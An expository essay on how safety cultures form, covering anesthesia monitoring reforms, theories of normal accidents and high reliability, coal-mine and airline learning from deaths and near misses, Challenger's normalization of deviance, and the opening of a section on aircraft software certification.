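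Harmless incidents are useful partly because they are so common. Suppose a large hospital gives 20,000 anesthetics a year and a mistake kills one patient in 10,000. The staff have two deaths a year to study, probably with different causes, and they may not agree on whether the anesthesia or the illness was responsible. Suppose also that a breathing hose comes off in one operation in 500, and someone nearly always notices in time. The staff then have 40 disconnections a year from which to learn which joint comes loose, at what point in the operation, and what alerted the person who noticed. That person knows the danger but, because no one died, has less reason to fear a lawsuit for talking about it.

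Cooper's method has limits because people forget incidents and may describe some kinds more readily than others. The figures therefore give a rough idea of how common each type was relative to the others, but not of how often any of them happened. The most common harmless mistakes are also not necessarily the ones that kill. Some disconnections had killed patients, so their link to deaths was clear, but researchers had to assume that link for other types. Later studies of other industries have tested how much organizations learn from near misses.

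Hospitals may also differ. Early results from a second hospital showed that replacing the anesthetist partway through an operation caused as many incidents as it revealed, unlike at the first. *An analysis of major errors and equipment failures in anesthesia management* (Cooper, Newbower and Kitz, 1984) later reported more than 1,000 incidents gathered from 139 anesthesiologists, residents and nurse-anesthetists.

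Cooper's 1978 study showed anesthesiologists where to look for problems, but the profession needed other pressures before it acted. The first monitoring standards based on this approach came seven years later.

### Insurance, television and a new foundation

By then American anesthesiologists were in financial trouble. In the mid-1970s commercial insurers began to abandon malpractice insurance, and those that remained raised premiums to several times their earlier level. Ellison Pierce headed anesthesia at another Boston hospital, the New England Deaconess, and his department had taken part in Cooper's research. He later recalled in *ASA Monitoring Guidelines* (Pierce, 2002) that anesthesiologists in many areas paid two or three times the average for all doctors. One Arizona anesthesiologist's yearly premium rose from $20,000 or less to $50,000. In *Risk Modification in Anesthesiology* (Pierce,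 1986), he attributed the high premiums to the severity of the injuries. Anesthesia produced only 3 or 4 percent of malpractice claims but more than 10 percent of the money paid out.

Insurance also drew attention to deaths that any one anesthetist rarely saw. In the mid-1980s Pierce put the death rate from anesthesia at between one in 10,000 and one in 4,000, so an anesthetist with 800 patients a year could work for five to twelve years without losing one. He thought this rarity was one reason hospital staff and managers lost interest in preventing deaths. An insurer that covered many hospitals had to pay for accidents at all of them, and it could pass the cost on to anesthetists who had never had an accident.

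On 22 April 1982 the ABC television program *20/20* broadcast "The Deep Sleep: 6,000 Will Die or Suffer Brain Damage". It showed a patient in a coma whose anesthesiologist had turned off the oxygen instead of the nitrous oxide at the end of the operation. A guest described a New York hospital where two people had to cover the anesthesia in five operating rooms. When the host asked how they managed, the guest said they "run quickly and pray a lot", as Pierce recalled in *Looking Back* (2007). Cooper writes that many patients arriving for surgery the next day asked whether their anesthetist would use an oxygen analyzer, which checks that the gas contains enough oxygen, and he thought the honest answer in most cases was probably no.

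The program described accidents that had been happening for years, but now patients heard about them. No unusual disaster had prompted the program.

Pierce was about to become president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA), and he used the broadcast to get the society to create a committee on patient safety. In 1984 he, Cooper and Richard Kitz, the head of Cooper's department, held an international meeting on preventable anesthetic deaths and injuries. A British professor had suggested the idea after hearing Kitz lecture in England on Cooper's findings. About 50 people from five countries came to Boston and argued loudly, especially about monitoring equipment.

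At the end of the meeting Pierce proposed an independent safety organization, and the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation began work in 1985. It started with $100,000 from the ASA and matching gifts from Ohmeda, which made anesthesia equipment, and a foundation linked to Puritan Bennett, which did too (Eichhorn 2010, *The APSF at 25*). The heads of both companies sat on its first executive committee, along with the head of Harvard's malpractice insurer. The board also had seats for nurse anesthetists, drug makers and regulators, who could not easily have worked together inside a doctors' professional society. The manufacturers stood to sell more monitors if the foundation succeeded, though that does not mean the monitors were useless.

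The foundation mailed the first issue of its newsletter to 45,000 people in March 1986. It also paid for research that ordinary funding agencies would probably have turned down. *Anaesthesiology as a model for patient safety in health care* (Gaba, 2000) reports that the foundation spent about $1.5 million on grants in 13 years, which led directly or indirectly to 159 publications. One of the first grants went to David Gaba himself, who used a realistic mannequin to study how anesthesiologists solve problems in an emergency. Simulators let doctors practice rare crises and make mistakes without endangering anyone, much as Wexler's climbers had practiced on their dummy.

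Insurers also opened their files to the Closed Claims Project, which began in 1985. Anesthesiologists read old malpractice cases to learn how the injuries had happened. *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (1989) analyzed 1,175 of the project's claims, from 17 insurers. The reviewers had enough information to judge 1,097 of them and concluded that more monitoring could have prevented 31.5 percent of the injuries. The median preventable case was a death, and preventable cases cost 11 times as much as the others. The reviewers knew how each case had ended, which makes a missed warning look more obvious than it was, so 31.5 percent may be too high. Even so, the analysis suggested to insurers that better monitoring would prevent their most expensive claims.

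### What the monitors detect

The first monitoring standards came from Harvard's nine teaching hospitals. After several serious accidents there in the early 1980s, Harvard's malpractice insurer set up a committee to find ways to prevent more. The committee thought most of the accidents were preventable and noticed that many involved patients who were not breathing properly or getting enough oxygen. In March 1985 the hospitals adopted mandatory minimum standards, which *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986) presented as a way to protect patients and help hold down malpractice costs.

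The ASA adopted similar national standards on 21 October 1986. Some of the requirements were very simple, such as having a qualified person stay in the room throughout the anesthetic and keep checking the patient's oxygen, breathing and circulation. *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (Eichhorn, 2020) calls the standards the first detailed, minute-to-minute requirements for everyday practice in modern health care, though Canadian anesthetists had issued guidelines for basic practice by 1981. Many American doctors resented being told what to do and feared that lawyers would use any standard against them, but Pierce wrote that lawyers did not do so.

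Later versions required two newer instruments, the pulse oximeter and the capnograph. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. Blood carrying oxygen absorbs the two kinds of light differently from blood without it, so the oximeter can estimate how much oxygen the arterial blood is carrying, using only the part of the signal that rises and falls with the pulse. A capnograph measures the carbon dioxide in the gas a patient breathes out.

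The oximeter and the capnograph detect different problems, or the same problem at different speeds. Suppose an anesthetist gives a patient a drug that paralyzes the muscles and then mistakenly puts the breathing tube into the esophagus, which leads to the stomach, instead of the windpipe. If the patient has just breathed pure oxygen, the lungs still hold a reserve, and the oximeter may show a normal reading for several minutes. The capnograph shows the mistake within one breath, because the stomach does not give off carbon dioxide as the lungs do. The capnograph also quickly shows when a breathing hose has come off. But it does not detect too little oxygen in the gas supply, because a patient who is breathing normally still exhales carbon dioxide. The anesthetist then has to rely on the oxygen analyzer or, a little later, the oximeter.

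Oximeters also showed anesthetists mistakes they had not known about. Pierce wrote that anesthetists were surprised at how often a patient's oxygen fell, for example while they were inserting the breathing tube or when the patient reached the recovery room. Before oximetry, an anesthetist whose patient recovered often had no warning that anything had gone wrong.

### How much safer anesthesia became

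Anesthesiologists have claimed large gains in safety from these reforms. Eichhorn credits the foundation, the professional societies and changes in practice with cutting deaths and catastrophic injuries among healthy patients by a factor of 10 to 20. According to *Patient Safety*, the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, reported in 2000 that deaths from anesthesia had fallen from two in 10,000 to one in 200,000 or 300,000. In *Anesthesia safety*, Lagasse (2002) asked whether this success was a "model or myth" and compared this claim with published death rates from 1966 to 2000 and with more recent data of his own. The source the institute cited for its figures did not identify the studies behind them.

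John Eichhorn, who had led the writing of the Harvard standards, also tried to measure their effect. He looked for major accidents caused entirely by anesthesia among about a million healthy patients at the nine Harvard hospitals between 1976 and 1988. Islam and Auerbach report in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* that he found 11, only one of which happened after the standards were introduced. The difference was not statistically significant. The standards were in force for about a quarter of the period, so if they had no effect, two or three of the 11 accidents would have happened after their introduction on average, and there would have been one or none about one time in five.

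The Harvard figures also show that anesthesia was already very safe for healthy patients there before 1985. The death rate over the whole period was about one in 200,000, which implies about five deaths. Even if all five came before the standards, the earlier rate would have been only about one in 150,000. The standards therefore can't account for most of the apparent fall from two in 10,000. Part of that fall comes from comparing healthy patients with patients of all kinds.

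Death rates are also hard to compare because studies count deaths and patients differently. In 1989 Gerald Zeitlin compared two periods in Massachusetts and found a drop from 2.16 deaths per 10,000 anesthetics to 0.16. Richard Keenan pointed out in a review, *Has Anesthesia Mortality Been Decreased?* (1990), that the first figure came from a practice that had counted both its deaths and its patients. For the second, Zeitlin had counted malpractice claims instead of deaths and estimated the number of patients. Studies in Finland, Canada and France from around the same time still found one or two deaths per 10,000. Keenan thought the rate had probably fallen in the previous five years or so, but said nobody had yet proved it.

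A randomized trial would avoid these problems, and researchers ran one on pulse oximetry that assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have an oximeter or not. Doctors detected more episodes of low oxygen, and of too little blood reaching the heart muscle, in the patients who had one. But the two groups did not differ in hospital deaths or in complications after surgery.

The trial, though large, was far too small to show whether oximeters prevent deaths from anesthesia. If one patient in 10,000 dies without an oximeter and one in 20,000 dies with one, then in a trial of this size there would be about one such death in the group without oximeters and one or none in the group with them. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 470,000 patients in each group. Islam and Auerbach suggested that the benefit may be too small to detect in any feasible study. It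 could still be worth having, because Americans had about 20 million anesthetics a year in the 1980s, and halving a death rate of one in 10,000 would have saved about 1,000 lives a year.

The trial is evidence against a very large benefit for patients in general, including any large reduction in the complications it measured, which were much more common than deaths. Adding monitors can also do some harm. In a study of several intensive care units, an alarm sounded every 37 minutes, and 72 percent of alarms did not require staff to change anything, which may teach people to ignore alarms.

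*Improving patient safety in anesthesia* (2008) puts the death rate at as low as one in 250,000 for healthy patients. Gravenstein used two Australian studies from the 1990s to estimate that, among all patients, anesthesia killed between 200 and 1,100 Americans a year, or between one in 100,000 and one in 18,000 if 20 million anesthetics were given. Even the higher rate is less than a tenth of the one Beecher and Todd found in 1954, although the two estimates may cover different kinds of death. Anesthesia therefore very likely became much safer between the 1950s and the 1990s. It is still uncertain how much of the improvement came from the reforms of the 1980s and how much from better drugs, training and equipment.

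The evidence that anesthesiologists changed their behavior is stronger. Nearly all American anesthesiologists follow the voluntary monitoring standards, though compliance is not perfect. Gaba wrote in 2000 of reliable reports that anesthetists sometimes left paralyzed patients alone in the room, even in reputable hospitals. He also noted that patients still died after a breathing tube went into the esophagus, despite modern monitors.

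The changes have lasted. Trevor Kletz's newsletter at ICI lapsed soon after he retired, but the foundation was still publishing on its fortieth anniversary, long after Pierce retired in 2003. Eichhorn (2025), in *The Anesthesia Patient Foundation at 40 Years*, reread every issue and found that most of the early problems, such as mixed-up drugs and distraction in the operating room, kept coming back. Claims have continued to fall, from 4.9 per 100 American anesthesiologists in 2010 to 3.2 in 2019, according to APSF's *Anesthesiology Continues to Improve Patient Safety* (2021), though claims are only an indirect measure of harm.

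### What drove the reform

Deaths alone do not explain why reform came in the 1980s. Patients had been dying since 1848, and by the time the profession organized, anesthesia was probably killing a smaller share of patients than it had in the 1950s. Anesthesiology is strong evidence that deaths are not sufficient to produce a mature safety culture. We can't tell from this case whether deaths are necessary, because the expensive lawsuits and the ABC broadcast would not have happened without them.

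Money best explains the timing of the reforms. Pierce named the insurance crisis and the broadcast as the two major factors, and Gaba wrote that the crisis "galvanised the profession at all levels". Harvard's standards began with a question from its insurer. But high premiums hurt other doctors too. Sage's *Understanding the First Malpractice Crisis of the 21st Century* dates malpractice insurance crises across medicine to the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Other specialties did not respond by setting up anything like the foundation. Anesthesiologists, like other specialists, could have responded only by lobbying for limits on lawsuits.

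Anesthesiologists had an unusually good chance of reducing their accidents. Many of the worst ones happened because a patient didn't get enough oxygen, which an instrument could detect. Cooper had already shown which mistakes were common, and his findings led to the Boston meeting where Pierce had the idea for the foundation. New instruments helped, but they can't have started the reform, since the first standards asked mainly for things hospitals could already do, such as keeping an anesthetist in the room.

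Gaba thought the leaders were perhaps the most important factor. He, Pierce, Cooper and Eichhorn all held positions in the foundation and wrote much of its history, so they had some reason to see it that way. But someone had to persuade anesthesiologists to treat lawsuits and bad publicity as a safety problem, and Pierce had long been preparing to do so. In 1962 a senior colleague assigned him a lecture on anesthesia accidents, and he kept collecting cases afterward. One victim was a friend's 18-year-old daughter, who died during dental surgery because nobody noticed in time that her breathing tube was in her esophagus. Individual deaths gave Pierce his reason to act, but not enough of his colleagues joined him until twenty years after that lecture, when insurance costs and a television program persuaded them.

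## Research since 1984 on learning from deaths, small accidents and near misses

Jeffrey Cooper's study of mostly harmless mistakes showed anesthesiologists the dangers in their work, but one profession's experience can't show how well organizations in general learn from such mistakes, or how much more they learn from deaths. Since 1984 sociologists, psychologists and management researchers have studied both questions in mines, airlines, rocket launches and laboratory experiments. Their work began with a dispute over whether even the best safety culture can prevent serious accidents in every technology.

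### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote a paper on Three Mile Island for the commission that investigated it, and later a book, *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents will eventually happen in any system whose parts interact in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot easily see, and whose events follow one another too quickly for anyone to step in. At Three Mile Island, a failed pump, a stuck valve and a misleading light were all minor faults, but within minutes they combined into something the operators had never trained for. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the system's design, not because they are frequent.

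Perrow doubted that a better culture would help much. Operators need the freedom to improvise when parts interact unexpectedly, but they have to follow a plan at once when events move quickly. Perrow thought no organization could do both properly. Safety devices also add parts that can interact. He concluded that societies should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restrict recombinant DNA research, and keep improving chemical plants and airlines.

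Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, were more hopeful. In a 1991 article, Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini described high-reliability organizations, including air traffic control centers and US Navy aircraft carriers. These organizations practiced trial without error, meaning they tried to operate without even a first serious failure because the harm would outweigh the lesson. On a carrier, senior officers give the orders in quiet hours. When aircraft are landing, authority passes to whoever has the relevant skill, and a junior sailor who sees something wrong can stop a landing. The same crew can therefore switch between following a plan and improvising, which Perrow had thought nearly impossible.

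But these organizations did not become reliable without deaths. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and two years later Congress created the agency that became the FAA. A fire aboard the carrier *Forrestal* killed 134 men in 1967. The Berkeley researchers showed that people can run a dangerous system well without fresh disasters to learn from, but the organizations they studied had many earlier ones to learn from.

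The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, also at Berkeley, had already attacked the ideal of trial without error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that people cannot foresee most hazards, so a rule that forbids any trial until it is proved safe also prevents the experience that would reveal its dangers, and delays inventions that would save lives. He preferred many small trials, with errors that do little harm and are quickly noticed, and enough wealth and skill to recover from them. He accepted detailed prevention where people know fairly well what danger to expect.

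The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in a 1980 essay against nuclear power that trial and error makes sense only if the errors will be small and people can notice and correct them in time. Much of the disagreement is about this condition. Wildavsky's advice suited ICI, which could afford to abandon a plant that would not run properly. People who might not survive their first serious failure can follow it only if they can divide the work into trials small enough to survive.

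Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose a case that should have favored the high-reliability school, because the people in charge had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid accidents, and no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion. Yet he found many near misses in the military records. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so pilots there believed war had begun and ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

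Some safety measures created new dangers. The Air Force kept a bomber with nuclear weapons circling near its radar station at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could confirm whether the Soviets had attacked the station. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles away. If it had destroyed the station, commanders might have mistaken the crash for a Soviet attack.

Sagan concluded that Perrow was closer to the truth, partly because the military had learned so little from these events. Officers wanted to avoid blame, and secrecy kept reports from people who could have used them. Sagan's evidence that near misses happened is strong, but it is harder to judge why none of them ended in disaster, since either good safeguards or good luck could explain it.

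Later researchers looked for a position between the two schools. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) compared them with a third, engineering-based approach, and thought Perrow too pessimistic and the high-reliability researchers too optimistic. Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, accepted that incidents are inevitable in a complex system, but argued that an organization could become highly reliable over time by encouraging staff to report them and learning from the reports. Other researchers have since tried to measure whether organizations do learn from small failures, as his proposal requires.

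### Learning without an accident

In *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (1987), the organizational psychologist Karl Weick considered how people can learn to run a system when trial and error is too dangerous. They may know least about the failures that would do the most damage. He proposed imagination, simulation, stories and other people's experience as substitutes. He thought stories were especially useful because people who hear how colleagues got into and out of trouble learn what can go wrong in their own system and how to handle it.

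Several fields had already found some of these substitutes. HAZOP teams imagine failures systematically, Trevor Kletz's weekly discussions relied on stories, and the climbers' dummy was a simulator. Stories depend on a past accident or near miss, but a HAZOP team can identify a failure that has never happened anywhere.

Weick also called safety a "dynamic non-event". People have to keep working to prevent accidents, but when they succeed, nothing happens. In *Doing No Harm* (2010), Vogus, Sutcliffe and Weick observed that hospital administrators watch infection rates but don't necessarily track the patients who didn't fall. James Reason warned in *Achieving a safe culture* (1998) that when people see nothing happening, they presume that nothing will happen as long as they go on as before.

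Reason thought this complacency comes most easily where the safeguards are best. He compared the layers of defense in a modern plant to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an accident happens only when the holes line up, so a safeguard can stay broken for years with no visible result. Nuclear plant operators also sit far from the reactor, so they can't see the hazards as directly as miners and construction workers can see most of theirs.

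Without feedback, a culture can drift far from safe practice. Reason's example is the Royal Navy between the early 1860s and the late 1880s, when Britain was at peace with the other great powers and officers won promotion by keeping their ships shiny. Sailors took the watertight doors off their hinges and polished them until they were no longer watertight. Even a clear warning may not prompt action. Shortly before Barings Bank collapsed in 1995, its London managers noticed that they could not account for tens of millions of pounds in the Singapore office's dealings. The treasurer later admitted that balancing the books should have come first, but said there was always something more pressing.

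Reason proposed changing what people do and letting their attitudes follow, because managers can change practices much more easily than adults' values. According to *Engineering a Safety Culture*, this means that managers must not only protect staff who report from punishment, but also make reporting easy and quickly give staff useful feedback.

British Airways staff also scanned flight data recorders for events outside safe limits, a method that did not rely on anyone's honesty. A representative of the pilots' union discussed serious events with the crew without identifying them to managers.

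Hospitals provide some evidence that managers can build a safety culture this way. According to Vogus and colleagues, treatment errors and infections were less common where leaders visibly put safety first. Most of this evidence is correlational, so good leaders may be more common in hospitals that were already safer. Hospitals also show that deaths may lead to little improvement in safety. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed as many as 98,000 Americans a year, but Vogus and colleagues found a decade later that health care had resisted improvement. They blamed a professional culture that prizes doctors' autonomy and treats an error as one person's fault.

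### What coal mines learned from deaths

Reason had said that conversions after a disaster are often short-lived, but he had no measurements. Peter Madsen, a management researcher at Brigham Young University, supplied some in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (2009). He used federal records of American coal mines from 1983 to 2006 to estimate how each accident changed the chance of a later fatal one. The sample covered 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents, according to the university.

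| Earlier event | Change in the chance of a fatal accident | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accident at the same mine | About 85 percent lower | Two years, then fading to nothing by about the fifth |
| Minor accident at the same mine | 7 percent lower | One year |
| Fatal accident at another American mine | 2.5 to 3 percent lower | Several years, strongest after three or four |

Madsen's results count against what some scholars had argued, that organizations learn almost nothing from disasters because managers dismiss them as flukes or investigators look for a scapegoat. He had expected organizations to learn, but was surprised by how quickly they forgot.

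The 85 percent reduction applies to a small risk, since a mine had a fatal accident about once in 250 years of operation. If the effect holds for two years and then declines steadily to zero over the next three, it removes about three years' worth of ordinary risk, or a 3 in 250 chance of a fatal accident. The extra care that follows about 80 fatal accidents would therefore prevent about one further fatal accident at the same mines.

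The much smaller effect on other mines may matter more. The industry had about 39 fatal accidents a year, and 2.5 percent of that is about one a year. The effects of dozens of accidents can't simply be added together, and an effect this small is hard to separate from other changes in American mining. BYU suggests that the effect grew after three or four years because of tighter regulation. Even so, a field probably gains more when news of an accident reaches everyone than when only the mine where it happened takes more care.

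By the same calculation, one fatal accident improves a mine's own safety as much as about forty minor ones. But minor accidents are far more common and harm people much less. This fits the mildest claim about deaths, that they speed up learning but other events can take their place. Madsen thought mines were learning too little from their minor accidents and wanted investigators to put less effort into finding someone to punish.

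His data could not show why a death had such an effect. He thought it reminded miners to follow safety procedures they already had. If so, the deaths renewed people's attention but taught them little. He also noted that 37 percent of the industry's workers left their jobs each year. If they left at random, only about 10 percent of those who were at a mine when someone died would still be there five years later. The US Navy deals with the same problem by teaching every new group about the *Thresher*.

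Madsen's study cannot test whether deaths are necessary for a safety culture to mature, because people had been dying in coal mines for centuries. American mines already operated under a strict federal law passed in 1969, a year after an explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners. He measured how deaths affect how careful people are within an established system of rules, and a field that has never had a fatal accident may not have such a system.

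### Why a clean record is weak evidence

As at BP's refineries, a long quiet period is weak evidence of how safe a mine is. If the chance of a fatal accident is p each year, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an average mine, p is 1/250, so the chance of 20 years without a fatal accident is 92 percent. For a mine with twice that annual risk, it is 85 percent.

Suppose an inspector thinks a mine is equally likely to be average or twice as dangerous as average. After 20 years without a fatal accident, she should be only 52 percent confident that it is average. To be 95 percent confident, she would need more than 700 years without one.

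The same arithmetic helps explain why people don't notice when a reform lapses. If people at a mine forget its last fatal accident after five years, its risk returns to the ordinary level, and the mine will then most likely run for decades without another. Its managers could easily take those years as proof that the reform was still working.

Pooling records from many mines shows the difference. We would expect about eight fatal accidents in 20 years among a hundred average mines, and about 16 among a hundred of the more dangerous kind. Regulators and insurers who see many mines can therefore learn things about their safety that no single manager can. But pooling is not possible if a technology has only one or two operators, or if a serious accident could happen only once.

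Failures that kill nobody can provide more data. In a 2010 study of the world's orbital rocket launches, Madsen and Vinit Desai compared what organizations learned from successes and from failures. Failed launches improved later performance more than successful ones did, and the knowledge gained from failures faded more slowly. How much an organization learned also depended on the size of the failure. Most rockets carry satellites rather than people, so most of these failures lost money but killed nobody. The study is good evidence that organizations can learn from recoverable failures, at least when the failures are obvious to everyone, as failed launches usually are.

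### Near misses that look like successes

A near miss is easier to ignore than an accident because it ends well. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager. Each participant read that his mission had succeeded, that it had failed, or that only luck had saved it. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both much higher than the one whose mission failed. A manager whose bosses judge him this way has little reason to investigate his near misses.

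In further experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option, and those who knew of earlier near misses took the risk more often. Dillon and Tinsley found that near misses changed participants' feelings about the risk more than their beliefs about it, because participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Feeling safer after surviving a danger can be reasonable, since survival is some evidence that the danger is small, but that evidence would also be a reason to lower the estimate.

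Suppose long records show that a certain type of storm floods a house like yours one time in five. You have a 51 percent chance of staying dry through three such storms. If you do, you learn almost nothing about your risk, because that outcome was already about as likely as not. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) argued that people nevertheless take such luck as a reason to protect themselves less. Backcountry skiers make the same mistake about slopes that have not yet avalanched.

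Researchers have since repeated some of the work behind these experiments. Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out, and the classic 1988 experiment on it had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it in 2023 with 692 people, who judged medical decisions, and again found the bias. Professionals show it too. According to FORRT's *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, professional basketball coaches change their starting lineup more often after narrow losses than after narrow wins, although luck often decides close games, and a 2023 study confirmed the result. *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) reports evidence of outcome bias in how pilots judge close calls.

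How people interpret a near miss depends partly on whether they notice that disaster was avoided or that it came close. Dillon's group describes two types of near miss on PreventionWeb. If trees happen to stop a mudslide just short of a house, the owner may conclude that the house is safe where it is (a resilient near miss) or that the next slide could miss the trees (a vulnerable near miss). Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and that seeing it as a disaster that almost happened countered this effect.

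AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace safety professionals, reports that people took fewer precautions after near misses that seemed to show resilience. After near misses that seemed to show vulnerability, they took about as many as people who had heard of no near miss. Emphasizing vulnerability may therefore only prevent a loss of caution, without making people more careful. An organization that merely circulates news of its near misses could make its staff less careful.

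Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events*, attributed risky choices after near misses to neglect of base rates, meaning how often such events end badly. Construal level theory holds that people neglect base rates more when they think about a case in concrete detail. If this is right, people who hear a vivid story of a narrow escape should also hear the overall odds.

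Most of these experiments tested individuals making hypothetical choices in a few minutes. Organizations have engineers, records and formal reviews, which ought to help, but the space shuttle program had all of these and still had two fatal accidents.

### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built in sections, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. Hot gas was never supposed to reach the rings, but on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, it burned part of one. Engineers studied the damage, calculated that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal, noted that a second ring sat behind it, and accepted the risk. When later flights came back with worse damage, they went through the same steps and accepted that too.

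IRMI's *Normalization of Performance Deviations* notes that four shuttles flew 24 missions before the Challenger accident, and that the signs of O-ring trouble had no significant consequences. By the time the engineers were seriously worried, damage that would once have counted as a design violation had become routine.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that engineers and managers had mostly followed the rules, though she had expected to find managers breaking safety rules to keep to the schedule. They had recorded, reviewed and formally accepted each problem. She called this process the normalization of deviance, in which departures from a standard come to seem acceptable because nothing bad has followed. Each acceptance was defensible by comparison with the previous flight, but hardly anyone compared the latest damage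 with the original design.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that the next morning would be too cold for the rings to seal properly. They recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest flight so far. NASA officials objected that rings had also been damaged in warm weather. The company's managers overruled their engineers, and the next day *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

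Both sides had looked mainly at the flights with damage. The presidential commission on the accident also considered the flights without any, and found a clear pattern. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damaged rings, as did all four flights below 66°F. If temperature made no difference, the seven flights with damage would include the four coldest only about once in 300 times. The commission knew where to look, so the odds overstate how obvious the pattern should have been before the accident. But the temperatures and the damage were on record before anyone died, and comparing them would have taken an afternoon.

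After the 1986 accident, NASA's crewed program focused on safety again "for a number of years", according to NASA (2013), while the people who wanted to cut costs turned to robotic spacecraft. On 1 February 2003, NASA lost the shuttle *Columbia* and its crew of seven because a piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without disaster, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. NASA had learned a great deal about O-rings from the 1986 deaths, but it still came to accept another departure from the design as normal.

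Banja (2010), in *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery*, described the same process in medicine, where flagrant departures from standards can persist for years. But researchers usually write such accounts by working backward from a disaster. Tinsley has observed that near misses come before many man-made disasters and that organizations often fail to use them. To know how well near misses predict disasters, researchers also need to count the ones that no disaster followed, which requires records from a whole industry.

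### Which near misses airlines learned from

American airlines keep records of minor incidents and near misses. *The invisible work of risk management*, published in Risk and Regulation, reports that most flight safety investigators work for airlines and never visit a crash site. One of their main jobs is to review staff reports of these smaller events.

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used data from 1990 to 2007 to test whether airlines became safer after accidents and near misses. It compared each airline with itself over time, so that lasting differences between airlines, such as size, would not distort the results. Airlines became safer after accidents, both their own and other airlines'. They also became safer after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those without a clear warning of serious danger.

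Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* explains that airlines learned from a near miss only if people already recognized that kind of event and knew it had caused accidents before. Airlines seem to have learned little from other near misses, even though any of them might have been the first sign of a new danger.

One example is Southwest Flight 1455, which ran off the end of a fairly short runway at Burbank, California, on 5 March 2000. It went through a metal blast fence, crossed a street and stopped near a gas station. The pilots had come in steeply and fast, a technique known as a "slam dunk" landing. The technique had worked before, and investigators concluded that it would probably have worked again on a longer runway. Because the earlier landings had ended safely, they had not looked like near misses.

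Even a precise count of near misses can be hard to interpret. Researchers used a month of surveillance data from four large airports to find every time two aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision. No aircraft collided. Atlanta had 21 such events and Memphis had five, but Atlanta was much busier. The rate was about one in 12,000 encounters between aircraft at Atlanta and one in 3,300 at Memphis. Memphis may have been more dangerous, or its controllers may have been skilled at moving aircraft close together. With only five events in a month, chance could also explain part of the difference.

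The airline study suggests that learning from near misses can only partly replace learning from deaths. Near misses can keep people alert to dangers that have already caused accidents, but people are likely to overlook them when the danger is new. People in a young field know of few kinds of accident, so they may overlook most of their near misses unless they have worked out beforehand what a serious failure would look like. A hazard study can provide that description without an accident, and so can experience from another field, as when molecular biologists borrowed precautions from laboratories that handled dangerous germs.

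Madsen and his colleagues examined anomalies on NASA missions between 1989 and 2010, and Design World's *What Your Company Can Learn from NASA's Tragedies* (2014) reports that people recognized more of them as near misses when leaders stressed safety and when the project seemed important. NASA had lost *Challenger* before that period and lost *Columbia* during it, so the study cannot show whether leaders would have the same effect in an organization that had never lost a crew.

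## Software reliability: one culture built for lethal systems, another for failures that can be undone

When engineers began to rely on software to help fly airliners, they had no crashes caused by software to learn from, so they had to work out beforehand how a program might kill people and how much checking it needed. Companies that ran websites a generation later could let their software fail, repair it within the hour and learn from what had gone wrong. Both groups developed strong habits of managing failure without waiting for their own software to kill someone.

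### Checking software in proportion to the harm it could do

RTCA, an American organization where manufacturers, airlines and regulators agree on technical guidance, issued DO-178 in 1982 for companies writing aircraft software. According to Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C*, the first version prescribed fixed procedures, mostly for documentation and testing. A 1985 revision suggested putting more effort into software whose failure would have worse consequences, and in 1992 RTCA rewrote the guidance completely as DO-178B. The current version, DO-178C, left the core of DO-178B mostly unchanged.

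Engineers first ask what would happen to the aircraft if a function stopped, malfunctioned or activated when it shouldn't. The worst consequence determines the software's level, which sets how many objectives the developers must meet. The figures in the table come from Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011).

| Level | What a failure could do | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Objectives |
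|---|---|---|---|
| A | Prevent the aircraft from flying on and landing safely | 1 in a billion | 66 |
| B | Greatly reduce safety margins or overwhelm the crew | 1 in 10 million | 65 |
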